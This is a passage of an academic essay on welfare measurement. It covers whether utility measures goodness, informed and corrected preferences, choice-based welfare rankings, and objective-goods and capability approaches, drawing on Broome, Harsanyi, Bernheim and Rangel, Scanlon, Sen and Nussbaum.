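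Although 50 years is halfway between 30 and 80 in utility, it may not be halfway in how good it is for her. The gamble offers 55 years on average, and there are two ways to explain why it is no better than 50 years for certain. Later years might add less to her life, so that the 20 years from 30 to 50 do her as much good as the 30 years from 50 to 80. In that case, 50 is halfway in goodness too. Or every year might do her the same amount of good, and the risk itself might be bad for her. Then 50 is only 40% of the way from 30 to 80 in goodness. If both explanations are partly right, 50 is between 40% and 50% of the way.

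Broome calls the economists' assumption that utility measures amounts of good "Bernoulli's hypothesis". If it is true, a utility of 50 is halfway in goodness between 0 and 100. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game of chance with an infinite average payout, for which no sensible person would pay very much. He explained this by assuming that money does people less good the more they have, and that a gamble is worth the average good it would bring. So $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of nothing or $200. Broome notes that Bernoulli could easily have allowed risk to a person's good to be bad in the same way as risk to her money, but he didn't.

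The hypothesis makes no difference to decisions that affect only the woman. The operation is better for her than 50 years for certain, whether or not 50 is halfway. But if a hospital must choose between helping her and helping someone else, it needs to know how much good each patient would gain.

### Is fifty halfway?

Broome (1993), in *Qalys*, argues against Bernoulli's hypothesis with the example of Amanda. For her, ten years in a certain state of poor health are as good as five years in good health. She is also indifferent between those ten years of poor health and a gamble with a 71% chance of ten healthy years and a 29% chance of immediate death. If death counts as zero, the hypothesis implies that the ten years of poor health are 0.71 times as good for her as ten healthy years. Broome thinks it much more plausible that they are half as good, because they are as good as five healthy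 years and Amanda doesn't care less about later years. She asks for a 71% chance because she dislikes taking risks with her good.

This is persuasive only if five healthy years are half as good as ten. Broome admits that nothing in Amanda's preferences shows this. Her first five healthy years might do her more good than the next five, in which case 0.71 could be the right figure. He concludes that we can't use the structure of a person's preferences alone to find out how much good something does her, and that we need an ethical inquiry into what her good consists of.

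Broome also gives the best argument in favour. It starts from the idea that one amount of good is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two. The gamble is better than 50 certain years in one respect, because the woman might get 80, and worse in another, because she might get only 30. The chances are equal and the gamble is exactly as good as the certain years, so the possible gain and the possible loss count equally. If that makes them equal amounts of good, then 50 years is halfway in goodness between 30 and 80. On its own the argument is weak, because the risk might be bad in itself, and that badness could be part of what we are weighing.

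Harsanyi strengthened the argument in 1955 with a theorem about several people, which Broome states in terms of betterness. The theorem assumes that what is better for each person and what is better overall both satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that overall betterness follows from what is better for individuals, which implies that two prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. From these assumptions, Harsanyi proved that a sum of individual utilities can represent overall betterness.

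Suppose that for each of two patients, 50 more years of life are exactly as good as an even chance of 30 or 80, and that their lives count equally. A coin toss will decide which patient gets 80 years and which gets 30. The toss is exactly as good for each patient as 50 certain years, so overall it is exactly as good as 50 years for both. Since the patients count equally, the two possible outcomes of the toss are equally good. The axioms imply that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. So one patient living 30 more years and the other 80 is exactly as good as both living 50.

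The utilities give the same result, since 0 + 1 = 0.5 + 0.5. The numbers we derived from one person's gambles are also the right ones for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, which makes it more plausible that they measure amounts of good. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of good, can say that the two outcomes contain the same amount.

Prioritarians, who give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, can describe the tie differently. They can say that 30 and 80 years contain more good in total, because each year does the same amount of good, but that the inequality exactly cancels this advantage. They accept the same ranking of outcomes and need only a different measure of good. Broome thinks it is up to them to explain what that measure is. For length of life, the number of years is an obvious candidate, but a measure is harder to find for goods without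 a natural unit.

Others reject one of the theorem's assumptions. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin can be better than giving one person the larger benefit, because it gives both a fair chance. He therefore denied that overall betterness satisfies the axioms, and Machina's example of the mother supports the same objection. David McCarthy's version of prioritarianism also drops this assumption. Wlodek Rabinowicz keeps it, but denies that overall betterness always follows what is better for each person. If either objection succeeds, the two patients' outcomes need not tie, and the case for Bernoulli's hypothesis is much weaker.

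The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen and the economist John Weymark had objected that Harsanyi never showed that the utilities in his sum measure wellbeing, and that a sum of anything else isn't utilitarianism. Greaves replies that words such as "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their use of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi could therefore choose a scale and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. Sen thought that introspection gave him an independent sense of the gaps between levels of welfare. Greaves doubts that such a sense picks out a single scale, though she is tentative about what the words meant.

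The example of the two patients partly supports Greaves. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must rank the outcomes equally whichever way she measures good, so the remaining dispute about whether 50 is halfway is largely about what to call an amount of good. But the objections to the assumptions are substantive, since Diamond and Harsanyi would disagree about whether to toss the coin.

### What the numbers leave undecided

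Hammond also reaches a sum of utilities by adding assumptions to his decision trees. One is that it doesn't matter how different people's fortunes are linked. This implies that a coin toss that gives both patients 80 years or both 30 is as good as one that decides which patient gets 80 and which gets 30. Someone who cares about equality might deny this. Hammond doesn't need Bernoulli's hypothesis, because his utilities only represent how we ought to decide and needn't measure happiness or any other quantity. But he acknowledges that this moves all the difficulty into each person's utility function, which already embodies ethical values.

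Hammond's axioms leave open where to set the zero of the welfare scale, which matters when comparing populations of different sizes. He sets it at the level of welfare at which it becomes right to bring a person into existence, if nobody else is affected. Parfit had objected that if we add up welfare, an enormous number of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Hammond avoids this "repugnant conclusion" by allowing the zero to be high, so that a new life adds to the sum only if the person would be quite well off. Someone else could accept all his axioms, set the zero at a life barely worth living, and accept the repugnant conclusion.

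The example of the woman's remaining years has the same gap. It assumed that 50 certain years are exactly as good for her as the gamble, and the axioms only turned that judgement into a number. If 60 certain years were needed to match the gamble, u(60) would be 0.5, and the axioms would still hold. Hammond himself calls the formal structure "an empty shell" until someone adds ethical claims about which consequences matter and which decisions are right.

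## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Hammond's axioms turn ethical judgements into numbers but don't supply the judgements. One way to supply them without overruling people is to start from each person's actual preferences, remove the effects of ignorance and error, and use a utility function to represent the resulting informed preferences. Those preferences depend on what counts as an error, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

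### Harsanyi's informed preferences

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines a person's informed preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers B because he mistakenly thinks it is the best, though it would do little for his type of pneumonia. If he knew the medical facts, he would prefer A, so a utility function built on informed preferences gives A the higher number. Harsanyi proposes this kind of utility function for ethics and welfare economics.

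The correction does not change Ron's aims. He wants to get well and is wrong only about which drug will help. In Harsanyi's account, a person choosing between options makes factual assumptions about them and then decides how much each feature matters to him. New facts can change his preference without changing his attitudes. Two patients with all the same facts might still disagree about whether a longer life is worth more pain, and both preferences would be informed.

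A drug addict may already know that the drug weakens his control over his life and may ruin his health, work and family. He also enjoys it and knows that withdrawal would be very unpleasant. Harsanyi thinks we can find out his true interests only from the addict's own considered judgement. If the addict decides after careful reflection that he should quit, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, then quitting is his informed preference, even if he gives in to nearly every craving. But continuing is his informed preference if he decides just as carefully that he would be better off that way. Most terminally ill patients would presumably want to keep taking addictive painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

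Harsanyi says much the same about Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided to quit but seldom resists the urge to light up. His desire to smoke could be "stronger" because it feels more intense or because he acts on it, but neither shows what he prefers. That depends on which desire he would rather satisfy. By this test, the smoker who buys a pack every morning and tells her doctor she wants to stop has an informed preference for quitting, if she has thought it through and means it.

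Harsanyi adds a second step, which removes preferences that aren't genuine, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day that one wants to be rid of, or a liking for whatever is fashionable that one has talked oneself into. He admits that it can be hard to tell a disturbance from an unusual taste, and suggests that the more pointless the behaviour seems, the more likely it is to be a disturbance. He applies this to a man John Rawls imagined, who spends all his time counting blades of grass. But the man may know every relevant fact and be quite content. Discarding his preference because it looks pointless requires a view about what is worth doing, which Harsanyi meant to leave to each person.

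Even the first step depends on deciding which information is relevant. The philosopher James Griffin described someone who dislikes caviar but would love it if he trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that this person's informed preferences favour eating caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one, so they don't favour eating it today. This is a good answer, and it describes the outcome more fully, as Hammond did with the coin toss. But Harsanyi concludes that his theory works only if informed preferences depend on *relevant* information, and he has no general test of relevance.

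Whoever applies the filter must also use her own best information, which may be wrong. Two doctors who have read different studies may disagree about Ron's informed preferences. Ron will always think his informed preferences match his actual ones, because he bases both on the same beliefs. Harsanyi would estimate another person's informed preferences from what that person already wants (most patients want whichever drug works best) and from what knowledgeable people choose. If most people with experience of something value it highly, he would presume that someone with no interest in it would value it too if they knew more, unless something prevents them from enjoying it. The filter may therefore make the preferences of someone who really is unusual look more like everyone else's.

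Harsanyi counts only a person's present informed preferences. If a smoker will be glad in ten years that she quit, her future gladness matters only as much as she would care about it now if she knew it was coming. This view avoids combining preferences that change over a lifetime, but someone who thinks a person's future preferences count as much as her present ones will reject it.

### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

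Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposed a different filter, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, what would probably happen if she did or didn't satisfy a desire. If the desire survives, it is rational. Brandt wanted the test to work through facts and logic alone, so nobody may influence her with praise, blame or moral language. If the smoker spends some weeks imagining emphysema, the money she would save and the pleasure of the first cigarette of the day, and her craving fades, then it was irrational.

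Harsanyi found this unacceptable. Suppose an addict's craving survives the therapy, but he thinks he would be much better off without the craving. By Brandt's test the craving is rational, and Harsanyi asks why the addict should let a psychological procedure outside his control overrule his judgement. He could still try medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy. A defender of Brandt can reply that the wish to quit may survive as well, so the addict has two rational desires and must weigh them. But if he weighs them by how strongly they move him, the craving may outweigh the wish to quit, and Jack's case shows that what moves a person most isn't always what he prefers.

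Picturing facts vividly can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who pictured in detail what happens to food after people swallow it might no longer want to have dinner with friends. It would be odd to call her original desire irrational. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that a person can represent the same facts vividly in different ways, with different effects on her desires. Brandt's filter therefore needs a judgement about which way of representing the facts is right, although he designed it to avoid value judgements.

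In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that something is good for you if a version of you with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning would want you to want it in your actual situation. In *Moral Realism*, published the same year, he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

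The separation is useful because an informed person doesn't need the same things as an ignorant one. A smoker who knew everything about quitting wouldn't need a class on it, so the class would seem to have no value if we asked only what she would want for herself. Railton asks what she would want for her actual self, who lacks this knowledge, so the class can rank high.

The adviser also has to want the right things for the person she advises. David Sobel pointed out in 1994 that a fully informed person might look at her limited actual self with horror, as we might regard life after severe brain damage, and think that self would be better off dead. The adviser might also want the person to suffer for a good cause. To exclude such advice, we have to require the adviser to care about the person for her own sake and see her limited life sympathetically. These requirements rest on judgements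 about how to care for someone, which more facts can't supply.

### Choosing which choices count

Ron's doctor knows what Ron is wrong about. An economist often knows only that someone's choices vary with a detail that seems not to matter. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to rank options from such choices without asking what the person really wants. They describe a choice situation by the set of available options, X, and an "ancillary condition", *d*. This is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner would ignore in judging the result, such as the order of a list. The economist decides which situations to admit as evidence. If C(X, *d*) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from X under condition *d*, then

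x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, *d*) in any admitted situation where x and y are both available.

In other words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when she could have x. The ranking can't be circular, because Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something and that the economist admits at least one choice from every finite set of options. If x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, she could choose none of them when all three were available. They also prove that no other ranking compares more options without overruling an admitted choice.

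The ranking may still have gaps. Suppose a worker's employer offers two savings plans. Plan A puts 10% of her pay into a pension and plan B puts in 3%. At her first job, A is the default, meaning that she gets it unless she fills in a form, and she stays with A. At her next job, B is the default and she stays with B. So

C({A, B}, A is the default) = {A}

C({A, B}, B is the default) = {B}.

If the economist admits both choices, the plans are unranked, because the worker chose each one once when she could have had the other. No single utility function captures that result. If the economist excludes the choice at the second job, only her choice of A over B remains, so A ranks higher and we could write u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. Excluding the choice at the first job instead gives u(A) = 0 and u(B) = 1. The worker did the same things in every case, so which plan ranks as better for her depends only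 on which choice the economist excludes.

More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose a third employer has no default and the worker ticks the box for A. She has now chosen A twice and B once, but the plans are still unranked, because adding a choice can't rank two options when earlier choices between them conflict. Bernheim and Rangel considered following the majority. But there is no natural way to count choices, since an economist can keep adding slightly different versions of a situation, and people may choose best in unusual conditions. The economist could instead ask the worker which of her choices to respect, but her answer would be another choice, and the economist would have to justify giving it special authority.

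Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers from this that they want to be run over. If a short quiz showed that the worker thought she couldn't opt out of plan B, the economist could exclude that choice. Similarly, Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that addictive drugs disrupt how the brain forecasts rewards when a user encounters cues such as the sight of the drug, so an economist should disregard choices made near such cues and look at what the user commits to in advance. For the smoker, this could mean ignoring what she buys at the tobacco counter and respecting a decision she made at home to enrol in a treatment programme.

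This works less well if the worker understood both forms perfectly and accepted the default each time, because neither choice can then be excluded as a misunderstanding. An economist who excludes the choice of B because it would leave the worker poor in old age has already judged that A is better, so the formula's result only reflects that judgement.

Calling the default an ancillary condition also requires a judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose for the person. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option. Being the default is about how the worker chooses, so they class it as an ancillary condition. They allow that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere. For instance, if the worker reads the default as her employer's advice, "A when recommended" and "A when not recommended" might be different options, and her choices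 would no longer conflict.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, makes a general version of this criticism. It argues that a preference ordering can't show what counts as "full information" or which conditions are "ancillary", so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in outside judgements about human flourishing. The paper favours modelling people's values and reasons directly, though it acknowledges that such models are still mostly theoretical. The savings plans support its criticism, but some outside judgements are more controversial than others. Disregarding the choice of someone who misread a form requires far fewer ethical assumptions than disregarding the choice of someone who cares little about retirement.

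### What information did to the demand for light bulbs

Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, measured how much people changed what they would pay for light bulbs after reading information about them. They recruited 1,533 people through an online panel designed to represent the US population. Each had $10 to spend and chose between a pack of one compact fluorescent bulb and a pack of four equally bright incandescent bulbs. Both packs sold for about $4 online. Participants made 15 choices at different relative prices, read two screens of information, and then made 15 more. The researchers picked one of the 30 choices at random and carried it out, so people had a reason to choose what they wanted.

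A randomly chosen treatment group read that eight years of light, including electricity, would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. They then had to work out the difference in a quiz. The control group read about sales trends and the number of bulbs in American buildings.

Before reading anything, participants would pay an average of $2.90 more for the fluorescent pack than for the incandescent one. The cost information raised that premium by an average of $2.30. When the packs cost the same, about 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The effect varied widely, and many people still wanted incandescent bulbs after learning what they cost to run.

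To draw conclusions about welfare from these results, Allcott and Taubinsky assumed that the information was a "pure nudge", meaning that it informed everyone who didn't know about the costs, made everyone pay full attention to them, and had no other effect. They could then treat people's choices after reading the screens as informed. On this assumption, and leaving aside pollution and other effects on third parties, a subsidy of about $3 per fluorescent bulb would be best. A ban on incandescent bulbs would do more harm than good, because the losses to people who still preferred them would outweigh the gains to those who had been ignorant or inattentive.

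Allcott and Taubinsky call the assumption "perhaps the greatest weakness" of their approach, but they tested parts of it. After two prompts, 89% of the treatment group had answered the quiz correctly, and leaving out those who hadn't barely changed the average effect. Some participants might have chosen the efficient bulb to please the researchers. To check this, part of the treatment group also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The effect for these participants wasn't statistically distinguishable from the effect for the rest of the treatment group.

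It is harder to say whether people made *full use* of the information, as Harsanyi's definition requires. They learned that the fluorescent bulb would save $40, but the average premium they would pay for it rose by only $2.30. Many may dislike fluorescent light, and some may already have known about the savings. Others may give too little weight to a long series of small savings, a bias that Allcott and Taubinsky say their screens might not correct. An observer who thinks a reasonable buyer would value the savings at nearly $40 will conclude that these preferences are still not fully informed. The experiment can't show whether that observer is right, because it measured how people responded to the information, not how they would respond if they reasoned perfectly about it.

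Where people got the information may have mattered too. Allcott and Taubinsky also randomly gave information and subsidies to shoppers at a large home improvement retailer. The information had no statistically significant effect on the share who bought fluorescent bulbs, and the researchers could rule out an effect much above 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. Shoppers who weren't given the information may have seen similar information in the store, or the setting may have distracted people.

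### Is there one fully informed point of view?

What it is like to live a certain life may be impossible to convey on a screen, unlike facts about electricity bills. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that comparing two lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and that no one person could know this about every life open to her. Suppose a woman could either grow up in a strict religious community and never know anything else, or travel the world and mix with all sorts of people. If she travels first, she can no longer experience the community as someone who has known nothing else. If she grows up there first, her travels will feel different from those of someone who didn't.

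She might live one life, forget it, live the other and finally remember both. But the memories must then return to someone with particular tastes, and we have no reason to expect the devout woman and the traveller to judge them the same way. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati similarly objected that absorbing so much experience would change a person's character. The traits that help her appreciate one life may keep her from appreciating another, and a person with no such limits might be so different from her that it isn't clear why that person's opinion should count.

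These arguments are a serious problem for anyone who defines a person's good by what she would want if she knew everything, but they are much less of a problem for smaller corrections. Ron needs to learn only one fact about a drug, and learning it won't make him a different person. Harsanyi himself notes that someone who drinks coffee every morning hasn't compared it with every other drink, but that finding a better one would hardly change his life. The choice between religious seclusion and travel is much more important, and the experience a person lacks when making it could change her life completely.

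A defender of informed preferences could also accept that there are several fully informed points of view and rank one life above another only if all of them agree. The result would be a partial ordering, like the one Bernheim and Rangel get from conflicting choices. The viewpoints might all rank travel above prison but disagree about travel and the religious community, which would leave those two unranked. Someone would still have to decide which viewpoints to include, and including only people who could appreciate the value of quiet devotion already assumes that quiet devotion is valuable.

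### Why correct preferences at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies preferring informed preferences to actual ones. If you want to know the temperature, you use a thermometer that works, because there is an actual temperature for it to measure. Similarly, someone who thinks that some things are good for people regardless of what they want can easily explain why we should listen to the well informed, because they are more likely to recognise what is good. But Harsanyi can't give this explanation, because he holds, against Thomas Scanlon, that friendship is good for us because we want it. If preferences make things good rather than detect what is already good, it isn't clear why ignorance should disqualify them.

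Harsanyi could say that informed preferences give more believable results, since nobody thinks the useless drug is better for Ron. Enoch regards this as ad hoc because it adjusts the theory to fit our convictions about what is good for people without explaining why the theory should need adjusting.

Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that information matters because a desire concerns its object as it really is. Ron wants a drug that will cure him, but he mistakenly wants one that won't. Correcting his mistake connects what he wants with the options he actually has, and doesn't require us to suppose that anything is good independently of his wants. One of Harsanyi's own observations supports this reply. He argues that people want real success, love and respect, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of them. People who want the real thing have their own reason to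 care about the facts.

The reply works for false beliefs, but not for everything the filters remove. It gives no reason to discard a desire just because it would fade after weeks of vivid imagining, or to rank a calm decision to quit smoking above a craving for cigarettes in someone who knows exactly what smoking does. Enoch's challenge is therefore strongest where a filter does more than supply or correct facts. Defenders of such a filter need another argument, perhaps that people should govern their own lives by reflection.

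### The rational agent within

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people always have hidden preferences that correcting for ignorance and error could recover. They think many behavioural economists imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. These economists can describe the shell in detail but never explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be complete and consistent.

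In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Others were offered a choice between a mug and various amounts of money, and said for which amounts they would choose the mug. Both groups could go home with the same things. The median valuation was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. It seems irrational for the wording to make such a difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

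Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Suppose we gave him perfect attention, unlimited information, faultless reasoning and complete self-control, but changed nothing else. He would know exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that one was better overall, he would choose it. But he might reach no such conclusion, and then it would be no mistake to follow his inclination, which would still depend on the display. Even if rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he might have to rank these two arbitrarily, and we would learn nothing from that ranking about what the ordinary Joe wants.

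They allow that some cases are different. A household that buys the same electricity on a more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, independently of anyone's judgement. Ron's case is similar, since one drug treats his pneumonia and the other doesn't. The objection applies where the facts allow more than one reasonable ranking.

Infante and colleagues include Bernheim and Rangel's method in their criticism because it discards choices made when a person's reasoning was impaired. But Bernheim and Rangel explicitly take no position on whether people have true utility functions. Bernheim defended the method in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), arguing that people may form their judgements on the spot and under the influence of context. He holds that economists should defer to those judgements unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood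 her options, and should accept an ambiguous result where the judgements conflict.

Suppose a student values the mug at $7.12 when selling and $3.12 when choosing, and understands both questions. In both cases she would pick the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so the mug ranks above $2 and below $10. At $5 she would pick the mug when selling and the money when choosing, so the mug and $5 are unranked, and no inner agent is needed to decide what the mug is really worth.

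This is a good answer to the charge of inventing hidden preferences, but it doesn't explain why we should defer to people's choices once those choices no longer reveal their underlying preferences. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can withstand Sugden's criticism, but only if economists rethink the normative basis for measuring welfare without paternalism.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, offers another way to do without the inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can use the structural standard to correct preferences without claiming that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but the student would be consistent whether she always valued the mug at $7.12 or always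 at $3.12.

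## Starting from goods instead of preferences

A ranking built on someone's preferences follows her own priorities, even after she has learned the facts and corrected her mistakes. Some philosophers and economists think the ranking should sometimes depart from those priorities. They start with things that make lives better, such as health and friendship, and rank outcomes by how much people have of them.

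### The man who would rather build a monument

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued that the strength of a stranger's claim to our help depends on what he needs help with, and needn't match how much it matters to him. His example is a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought the man's claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help with getting enough to eat would be, even if both kinds of help would burden other people equally.

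Suppose a village has $500 left in its relief fund, enough to buy either food for one hungry man or building stone for another, who is just as hungry but would choose the stone over food. If food matters equally to both men, a standard based only on their preferences gives the second man the stronger claim, because he wants the stone even more than food. Scanlon called such standards subjective and all others objective. He thought subjective standards gave results that most people would find badly wrong, and that in practice we seem to use objective ones.

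The builder may know what hunger does to the body and have thought about it for years, in which case his informed preferences also put the stone first. Harsanyi thought we could refuse to pay for something that is against a person's interests. For example, he thought we have no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, though we also have no right to use force to stop the alcoholic from drinking. But Harsanyi defined a person's interests by their informed preferences, so this exception gives the villagers no reason to turn the builder down.

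Scanlon's conclusion is about what people owe each other. Someone could accept it and still believe that the builder's life would go better with the monument. Hammond's utility function, which represents what ought to be done, could then rank food above stone, while Broome's, which represents betterness, would rank stone above food. It takes a further argument to show that a list of goods should replace preferences in judging how well the builder's own life goes.

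Scanlon also found the reasons for using objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular. The argument could become circular if the villagers say that food is more urgent because it is more important. The builder will ask how they know, since it isn't more important to him. They could answer that people of any religion can recognise hunger as bad, while only those who share his faith will see the point of the monument. But wide agreement that hunger matters doesn't show that the monument matters less.

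The example has also come up in arguments about whether governments should give poor people money or goods such as food. Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, rejects Scanlon's reasoning in that debate. Even if Scanlon is right, the villagers could respond to the builder's hunger by giving him $500 instead of food and letting him spend it on stone.

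### Substantive goods

In papers from 1989 and 1991, Scanlon turned from claims to wellbeing. According to Harsanyi, who was replying to those papers, Scanlon held that how well off a person is depends on the substantive goods available to her, and that a substantive good is anything that makes people's lives better. For examples, Scanlon referred to a list in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit suggested that the good things in life might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty.

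Harsanyi expanded this into a list of what nearly everyone wants:

- material comfort, and physical and economic security
- freedom to control one's own life
- good health
- work that suits one's abilities and interests, and the chance to develop those abilities
- deep personal relations in love, marriage and friendship
- having children and being a good parent
- knowledge, and an understanding of the world and one's place in it
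- enjoyment of beauty in nature and art
- the ordinary pleasures of life
- worthwhile accomplishments
- acting consistently with one's basic moral values

Some of the changes reflect Harsanyi's own theory. He replaces Parfit's "moral goodness" with acting on one's own moral values, and the awareness of *true* beauty with the enjoyment of beauty. A person could have Harsanyi's versions of these goods while holding bad values.

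A smoker might know all the risks and still say that her health doesn't matter to her. If her utility function represents her informed preferences, better health raises her utility only through other things she cares about, such as being able to work. If the function starts from a list of goods that includes health, better health counts in its own right. The builder is a harder case because his monument might qualify as a worthwhile accomplishment or as acting on his values, so the list alone doesn't rank food above stone for the monument.

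A list also leaves out things that people want but that don't affect how their own lives go. In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger with a disease that everyone believes is fatal, and you strongly want him to recover. Long after you have forgotten him, he does. Parfit found it implausible that this makes your life go better. Harsanyi agreed that excluding such desires would be sensible, but doubted that a special rule was necessary, because a sensible person would give them very low priority anyway. That reply doesn't fit the example well, since the wish was strong and not foolish.

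### What a person can do and be

Sen's version of this approach starts from what people are able to do and be. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) gives examples such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community, and appearing in public without shame. Sen calls these *functionings*, and a person's ability to achieve them her *capability*.

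Sen had set out the idea more formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). If *x* is the collection of goods a person has, her functionings are

b = f(c(x)),

where *c* turns the goods into their useful characteristics and *f* describes how she is able to use them. A bicycle, for instance, has the characteristic of providing transport. One woman can use it to reach a job across town, but for a woman who can't move her legs, *f* is different and the same bicycle may be useless. Each woman's capability is the set of all the combinations of functionings she could achieve, given the goods she could get and the ways she could use them. Two people with equal incomes can therefore have very unequal capabilities.

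The difference between functioning and capability matters when someone chooses to go without. Sen compares a person who fasts with one who starves because he has no food. Both are undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. A utility function that reflects this difference must rank outcomes that include both what happened to people and what they could have done.

Nobody could count every ability, since people can do endless trivial things, such as choosing between two nearly identical washing powders. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen wrote of the freedom to lead the kind of life that people "have reason to value". The word "value" excludes abilities that nobody cares about. The word "reason" means that people's present likings don't settle the question, because they can examine those likings and may come to reject them. (The economist Robert Sugden objects that this invites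 other people to overrule them.)

Sen has never drawn up a definitive list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he was willing to list important ones for a particular purpose but objected to a single fixed list that theorists had chosen without public discussion. He also thought that which capabilities matter most depends on circumstances. People discussing poverty in India in 1947 could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but by the time he was writing, internet access had become important too.

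The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, does give a list. Its ten headings are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She is willing to revise the list. She wants governments to guarantee the capabilities while leaving people free not to use them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that universal norms have no content unless they make some objects of desire more central than others. She adds that many people through history have preferred to deny women much of what is on her list. Where such preferences are common, a woman can appeal to a fixed list against her neighbours, even if they would exclude her from a public discussion of what belongs on it.

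### Adapting to deprivation

The main evidence for replacing preferences, rather than correcting them, is that people adapt to deprivation. Sen argues that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or resigned to their fate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems possible, because this saves them from constant disappointment. If we measure their wellbeing by their happiness or by how many of their desires they satisfy, they may not seem badly off, even though they are underfed and overworked.

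Some researchers doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in rural India, because a typical woman there, when asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's. Sen replied that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks about her own welfare, and that her failure to ask about her own share helps keep the division of food and medical care within the family unequal. He calculated that if India had had Africa's ratio of women to men, about 30 million more women would have been alive there. That figure is strong evidence of deprivation, but it doesn't show how women felt about it.

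Sen's best-known evidence about feelings comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The original report is probably Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). According to course notes from Pomona College, which quote Nussbaum's figures, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, and no widow chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition.

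The gap is striking, but according to the notes it could be misleading, because the women may have had other priorities. The contrast with the widows' real condition also relies on what was true of widows in general. Measuring how far these women understated their illnesses would require comparing each woman's answer with a medical examination.

Sen (2002), in *Health*, warned more generally that people's reports of their own health can be extremely misleading. Among Indian states, Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity but also by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with short lives and poor medical services, had one of the lowest. Disease by disease, Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen argued that people with better education and health care report more illness because they are better at recognising it.

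Studies of individuals often show a different pattern. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes a 2009 analysis in which S. V. Subramanian and colleagues used national surveys and found that people with less education reported more illness. The odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for those who had studied beyond secondary school. In data from 2014, Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. In the 2004 round of one national survey, older widows reported more illness than older widowers, the reverse of the result from 1944.

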